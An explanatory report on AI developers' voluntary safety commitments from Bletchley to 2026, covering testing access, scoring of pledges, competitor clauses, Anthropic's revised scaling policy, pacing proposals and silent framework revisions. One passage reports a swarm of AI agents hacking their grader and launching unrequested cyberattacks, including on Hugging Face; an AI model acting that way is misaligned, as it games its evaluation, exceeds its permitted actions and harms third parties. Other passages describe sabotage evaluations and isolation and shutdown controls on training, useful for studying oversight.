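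In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving UK AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that, as an American company, it should only have to comply with American rules. People at other developers worried that testing could leak their intellectual property or delay a release.

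Meta's answer is hard to reconcile with Sunak's speech but fits the chair's statement fairly well, since the statement gave the main role to the government of the country where a model is developed. The British and American institutes had signed a memorandum on joint testing only that month, as techUK's *The UK and US Announce a Partnership to Safety Test AI* (2024) describes. Clifford had predicted the worry about delay. But commercial pressure was probably not the only cause, since the institute was new, the contracts were complicated, and Clark's complaint was about practical difficulty.

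The newsletter's readers then argued about whether the companies had broken a promise. One suspected there had never been more than the vague statement from the summit. Another thought the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and broken its spirit, because none of them had denied it when journalists asked. That is fairly weak evidence, since a denial would have meant contradicting the prime minister in public. The newsletter's author rewrote the opening paragraph to make the uncertainty clearer.

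MPs took the stronger view of what the companies had agreed. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024, called the reported difficulties "if accurate, a major concern". It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, say whether developers had changed anything as a result, and name any developer that had refused access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department similar questions for its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* and got no reply.

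Access to models did improve. UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024), and the AI minister told Parliament that the total was over 30 by October 2025 (Narayan, 2025). These totals do not show which companies gave access before release. When an MP asked about the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" (Narayan, 2026).

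Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company, had promised UK AISI two weeks with every new model. An outsider checking whether it kept the promise would need to know the two-week term, which models it covered, and when the institute received each one. In the Bletchley dispute, the public knew only when the companies had released their models. There is good evidence that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did not do what Sunak had announced, but no evidence that any of them broke a specific term, because nobody has published one. The vagueness also suited both sides in 2023, because Sunak could announce an agreement and the companies could share the credit without committing to a date.

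### The Seoul commitments

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed in writing to assess the risks of their models before release, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below a threshold. Each company could choose its own thresholds.

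The companies also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had done this. Four more companies signed later, making 20, and eight of the 20 had still not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Comparing the original signatories with METR's list of published frameworks shows that the other five were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

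The deadline probably had some effect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it cannot have caused those. The other nine companies on METR's list published theirs afterwards, and several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in the days before the Paris summit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But publishing a framework is easier than delaying a model, and several companies later rewrote theirs.

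### Agreements with the American institute

In August 2024 the American testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Each agreement was between a named company and a named agency, unlike the Bletchley announcement.

The first joint tests with UK AISI followed within months. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, and published their findings in November. They measured its skill at biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. In December they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, but it did not cover safeguards. Both companies had therefore given UK AISI early access within eight months of the Politico report. The reports showed that testing before release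 was possible, but not whether it changed the models.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out whether companies had kept their White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator from what it had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments, some of which were as general as "protecting children".

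Here is how they got from the wording to a score for Amazon. The second commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Wang and colleagues turned it into four indicators:

| Indicator | Evidence for Amazon | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | Member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | 1 |
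| Shares information with government | None found | 0 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | Joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium | 1 |
| That forum shares information on risks | The Frontier Model Forum does | 1 |

Amazon scored three out of four, or 75 per cent. All 16 companies got the point for belonging to a forum, because they had all joined the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through their agreements with the American institute. To earn it, a company had to share something that was not already public, and testifying to Congress or selling AI to an agency did not count.

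The average score across all the commitments was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13 per cent.

The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, at 17 per cent in the paper's abstract, with 11 companies scoring zero. The average in the detailed results is 22.9 per cent, because Palantir has all three security points in the score table but is among the zeros in the abstract. The low scores do not prove that the weights were easy to steal, because companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements private and some of the signatories hardly develop models. But at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have said more.

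Labelling AI-generated sound and pictures had the highest average score, at 92 per cent, partly because companies whose models produced neither got full marks automatically. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way.

On public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. On red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every kind of risk in the commitment, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves.

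Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had disclosed, not press reports or leaks, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. For example, Google got no point for sharing information with government, although Politico had reported that it was the only company giving UK AISI early access. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their word. The scores therefore measure openness better than conduct. They can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was also doing something that undermined it.

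The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, might have scored the same 83 per cent without it. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, whereas King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care year by year. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent, though both groups had had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

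### Late and missing documents in 2025

In 2025 the argument shifted from model access to safety reports. A company that hasn't published a report may still have run the tests, but outsiders can't tell until the report appears, and by then people may have been using the model for weeks.

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. The card included OpenAI's finding that versions of its models without safeguards were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, as METR reports. Paying customers had been using the tool for three weeks before the public could read this finding. OpenAI said it had tested the tool thoroughly before releasing it to them.

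In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. There is some support for this in the wording of the July 2023 pledges, which covered only models more powerful than any already released, and OpenAI already sold stronger models than GPT-4.1. But the company was deciding for itself which of its models the pledges covered.

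Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it introduced the model as its most intelligent. Google said the release was experimental and that full documentation would come when the model became generally available. The public could already use the model, however, so calling it experimental made little difference to the risk. A short model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, appeared about three weeks later. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes campaigners' worry that releasing models this way let the company avoid its commitments.

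On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI released a letter in which 60 British lawmakers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of breaking its promises. The letter said that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". Time magazine's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* established that Google DeepMind had not given UK AISI the model before release. A spokesperson replied that the company had shared it with the institute, which was true, but the company did so after the launch. In 2024, Google DeepMind was the only company reported to be giving early access.

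The leading developers were releasing rival models within weeks of each other that spring, and in the race models, precautions weaken when competitors are this close. The late documents are only weak evidence that this happened, because publishing a report late saves a company writing time before the launch but does not show that anyone shortened the tests. UK AISI's lack of early access is stronger evidence, because outside testing takes time that a company in a hurry may not want to give.

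xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had never signed the White House commitments, but it had signed at Seoul. It published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, promised a revised version within three months, and missed that deadline. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, although OpenAI had left out a system card for GPT-4.1 three months before. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published no results until August, when it released a model card and the revised framework.

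## Safety promises made to depend on competitors, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, developers published safety reports late, which left them open to accusations of breaking their promises. Some developers had meanwhile begun adding competitor clauses, which made their promises depend on what other companies did and therefore harder to break.

### Clauses at four developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

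Google DeepMind used looser wording in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That condition can apply if other companies don't adopt such protocols, even if none of them releases anything dangerous.

Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Taken literally, "uniquely" means that a Meta model would not reach that level if an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's model, so Meta would not need a separate clause about competitors to release it.

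Anthropic had a clause much like OpenAI's until February 2026. Its replacement works in the opposite direction, starting from more modest promises and adding to them if Anthropic's rivals are careful or far behind.

### How small steps add up

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that already created by other available models. The idea is sensible in a single case. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a company that withholds a similar one protects hardly anybody. The idea becomes a problem when companies repeat the comparison after every release.

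Suppose Halden and three rivals take turns to release one model a month. Before the first release, the chance of a catastrophe involving AI is 1 per cent a year. All four companies' rules allow them to release a model if it raises the current risk by no more than a tenth, and every model raises it by the full tenth.

| Release | Risk before | Risk added | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 0.10 points | 1.10% |
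| 4th | 1.33% | 0.13 points | 1.46% |
| 8th | 1.95% | 0.19 points | 2.14% |
| 12th | 2.85% | 0.29 points | 3.14% |
| 24th | 8.95% | 0.90 points | 9.85% |

After two years the risk is nearly ten times as high, although no company broke the rule. The last release alone adds almost as much risk as existed at the start. An absolute limit of 2 per cent would have stopped the eighth release.

Each company in the example also takes the others' models as given. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, describes marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". None of the four companies can prevent the others' releases on its own, so each can honestly call the risks from the others' models unavoidable, even though the four could have avoided most of these risks by acting together.

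Fixing the date of the comparison solves part of the problem, because a rival's latest release can't change the threshold. OpenAI's biology threshold compares its models with the tools of 2021. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. But a threshold only establishes that a model is dangerous, and both companies can still cite their rivals when they decide how to respond.

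### Anthropic's pause commitment and its escape clause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the framework as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that grew stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next set in place before a model needed it.

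Anthropic's safety promises had an exception in a footnote, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. All of Anthropic's promises were therefore conditional in principle well before 2026.

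Many people did not read them that way, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct the impression. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. But he conceded that it had been easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

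By early 2026 Anthropic was close to facing a stricter requirement under its old policy. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a detailed case explaining how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it removed the threshold.

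### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to stop if Anthropic could not keep risk acceptable | No general promise to stop |
| Current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic must keep them or improve on them, whatever rivals do |
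| Security against theft by hostile states | A promise for later models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automation of AI research | Threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | Threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one |
| Later levels of ability | Outline of protections two levels ahead | Protections for the next level only |

A table in Section 1 of the policy sets out the new division between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks every developer should do. At each threshold, it thinks every developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic hopes to meet that standard for the less advanced dangers but does not promise to meet it alone.

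Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's policy under the revision-gap test, which is whether the new text permits something the old text forbade. Anthropic could now train a model that did an entry-level researcher's job without writing the detailed case the old version required, and could release a dangerous model without first invoking an exception. The revision did not lower any protection already in use.

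In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that posed significantly greater risks. Each report must describe the overall danger and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its protections with its competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must then approve the report.

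Reports like these would have shown everyone the rise from 1 to nearly 10 per cent in the Halden example, but they would not have prevented it, because the policy does not require Anthropic to stop adding risk once the total reaches a set level.

The other main addition was a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company promised to grade itself on them but said they were not "hard commitments".

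### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix to version 3.0 contains promises that depend on competitors. Two of them commit Anthropic to delay, but only for a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the new threshold for automating research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close to having one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If others do have such models and there is strong evidence that all of them are well protected, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

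Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's protections if they were clearly better and Anthropic could adopt them at similar cost. The promise covers less capable models too, but the company would not necessarily delay a release to meet it.

The appendix does not cover a close rival with weak protections. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model while Halden is a month behind and careless about security. Anthropic has no significant lead and its competitors are not all careful, so it has not promised to delay in this case. Race models predict that the temptation to skimp on safety is greatest in close contests like this one.

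Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. The old footnote kept Anthropic's protections in place unless the company could point to a reckless rival, whereas the appendix requires delay only when the company has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or well protected. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge this. Outside evaluators who could report reliably on several developers would therefore make these promises much more useful.

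### Anthropic's three reasons

In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biology questions. The company also reported that it had put its stricter protections into use in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. It then gave three reasons why the same approach would not work for more capable models.

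The tests had proved ambiguous. Anthropic had expected that a model would clearly cross a threshold and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

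Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. The company wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had made little progress in Washington.

Some protections might be more than any single company can provide. Anthropic's example was the highest of five security levels for model weights devised by RAND, an American research organisation. That level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it currently impossible to reach without help from national-security agencies.

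Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests or to be cautious, and Anthropic had been cautious, applying the stricter protections when it wasn't sure a model needed them. The ambiguity makes it harder to persuade others, but does not by itself explain why Anthropic should promise less. The argument about impossible protections is stronger, since a company that promises the impossible will eventually have to stop for good or break its word. However, the security standard that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations was RAND's fourth level, and RAND's view of the fifth does not show that the fourth is out of reach.

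All three reasons involve competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic changed its promises in advance, acknowledging in the policy itself that this situation had not yet arisen.

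### A partly favourable verdict

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate protections would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. Anthropic would not achieve the same effect by reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying the release.

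Critics feared that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat without copying its new Risk Reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to black out. An outsider had to review a Risk Report only if the report covered a highly capable model and left out important information.

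Critics argued that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should also have campaigned harder for regulation, because it considered the problem one that no company could solve alone. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and that it was "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place".

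Comparing Anthropic's options changed Williams and Freund's minds. The company could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that a model added little risk even when it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

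This conclusion depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If the old promise had even a modest chance of stopping a dangerous release, the loss is greater than they allow. The comparison also leaves out a fourth option, which they suggest elsewhere. Anthropic could have replaced the general promise to pause with smaller promises that it was sure it could keep on its own.

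### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, in April, it made clear that it might pause in situations the appendix did not cover. The text now says that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". Anthropic called this a clarification, which seems right, because a company can always choose to stop and a promise to consider stopping is not binding.

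Other changes strengthened outside checks. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, of 8 July, requires Anthropic to say so if it redacts material in a public report. But the same version narrowed access inside the company. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to the rest. It cited the sensitivity of some information and its growing workforce.

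The threshold for automated research, on which the promises to delay depend, changed twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means making two years' progress at the old rate in one year. If developers normally make a ninefold advance each year, they would have to make an 81-fold one.

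Under version 3.4, the threshold does not apply if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stays steady because something else is slowing down. Many people might expect the threshold to cover this case. Anthropic says it excludes the case because it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate may simply continue. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

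Anthropic has met several of its roadmap goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biology filters, nearly three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic had compared the system's findings with those of outsiders rewarded for the same work between April and September. This comparison is a more demanding test than simply stating that the work is done, although Anthropic still judged the result. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

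### The Pentagon dispute

The same winter, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Critics of OpenAI's agreement replied that its terms allowed broad military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

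The episode supports part of Anthropic's argument about acting alone, since the military still had a supplier after Anthropic refused. It is weaker evidence about pausing, because the dispute was about how a customer could use existing models, and no company had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. Refusing also brought Anthropic some reward, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's app download chart in the following days.

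Courts have since ruled differently on the government's two designations of Anthropic as a risk, which were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, and while it stands, a developer that restricts what the government may do with its models risks more than the loss of one contract.

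### The proposal to pace the frontier

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that was grading them and carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

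Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed researchers could learn more from current models, so an extra year or two would be valuable. He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded assessors, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second step raises legal problems, and Amodei said some forms of coordination would need government support. Competition law had been a similar obstacle for the chemical companies in Responsible Care.

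Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described growing support for the call among the heads of the largest AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops AI, both responded favourably. Their agreement committed them to little at that stage, since nobody had yet proposed a number.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed could preserve the leader's advantage, and Amodei had himself written that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The charge is plausible if the rule limits everyone's rate of improvement equally, because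 slower companies could not catch up. They could if the rule instead limited how far anyone may advance beyond a common safety standard.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded assessors, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the overall pace of development. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. These positions are evidence against the idea that Amodei simply wanted to protect his company, which would have more to gain from one lenient national rule and protection from lawsuits.

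Mowshowitz was less convinced by the "race to the top", Amodei's idea that a careful company at the front pushes others to adopt better practices. He argued that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead also pushes them to build more powerful AI, and that any improvement in their practices doesn't justify this if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate.

The speed limit is the part of Amodei's plan that outsiders can measure. It is a wait before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Anthropic would try 14 days, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer over time.

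In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the offer extremely weak. He supposed for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei had wanted in September. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Anthropic's trial shows that a company can adopt such a rule alone, but not that it will choose a wait long enough to serve the rule's purpose.

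Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said it might extend the delay in January. Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors evidently did not regard a short delay as a disaster, but the rise does not show that they welcomed it, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend.

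These steps are in tension with Anthropic's argument in February that it could not commit itself to the stronger protections alone, because nine months later it was slowing down alone. The two positions are compatible if the company can accept a delay of a few weeks while it is the leader, but not an open-ended pause. But the current policy contains neither the 14-day wait nor the six-week delay, so Anthropic could end both without revising it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework in January 2027 on the speed of development.

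### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI took a similar position on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the top of the company's scale. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent more computing power.

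Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the finding. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. The company responded with stronger safeguards for release, and that autumn it paused some training and shelved a later model.

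The 2025 framework concentrated on what a model could do and which safeguards it needed. The new rules give more attention to the training itself. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

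OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, turned much of this into working rules for three stages. During research, models stay in sealed computing environments, and frontier training has no live internet connection. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the isolation of these environments, and a central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company tests a model's alignment before employees can use it in their work, then monitors it closely. Public release requires further protection against misuse. The company reviews the model before it moves to the next stage, and says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

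Rules that begin during training can catch dangers that testing before release would miss. The Hugging Face incident, for example, did not involve a product on sale. These rules also slow OpenAI relative to less careful rivals. By December OpenAI was arguing, as Anthropic had, that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and it proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. To help track progress towards the limits, OpenAI decided to publish how well its models predict text over time. It has not specified where the first limit should be or what a company would have to show to pass it.

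## Measuring how safety frameworks have changed

When a developer rewrites its safety framework, it usually publishes some account of the changes. OpenAI listed twelve changes in 2025, and Anthropic explained at length in 2026 why it was dropping its general promise to pause. These accounts still left out many of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared old and new frameworks promise by promise and calculated how much the companies had omitted.

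Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected almost every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. Seven of them had revised theirs. The main results come from twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver. These pairs contain 710 commitments, counting a promise once for each pair it appears in.

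### Following a promise from one version to the next

Zhu counted any statement that the company will follow a practice as a commitment, whether it "must" do so or only "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one. The company might have kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments that had no counterpart in the older one.

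A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company must disclose, or what must follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker.

Zhu classified each material change by whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was "announced". If the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without explaining how it had changed, the change was "partly announced". If the account did not cover it, the change was "silent".

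| Status | What changed | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta used to withhold any model at its "high" risk level. It can now release one with sufficient safeguards. | Meta listed a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | Microsoft used to discuss improving its framework every six months. It now has to do so only every twelve. | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
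| Silent | OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. It now uses outside evaluators at its own discretion. | Nothing in the twelve-item list |

### Calculating the silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account does not identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a vague mention is enough:

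strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety framework between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and left out 27. The strict omission rate, which counts partly announced changes as omissions, is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 27 ÷ 86, or 31 per cent.

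These are high rates for an account of about 14,000 words. Anthropic was open about the biggest change, the end of its general promise to pause, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Readers also could not tell from the account that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document.

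Anthropic did not publish a redline (a marked-up copy that shows every edit) for version 3.0, its largest revision, although it published one for five other revisions. To see how much difference a redline makes, Zhu separately traced the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries clearly identified only three. Readers of the redline still had to work out which edits mattered.

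### Most changes to existing promises weakened them

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. The other four were all xAI's, so xAI has no silent revision rate. The other companies made 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64 per cent) were silent under the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) under the lenient one. The strict rate ranged from 48 per cent for Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision to 86 per cent for Microsoft's February 2026 revision.

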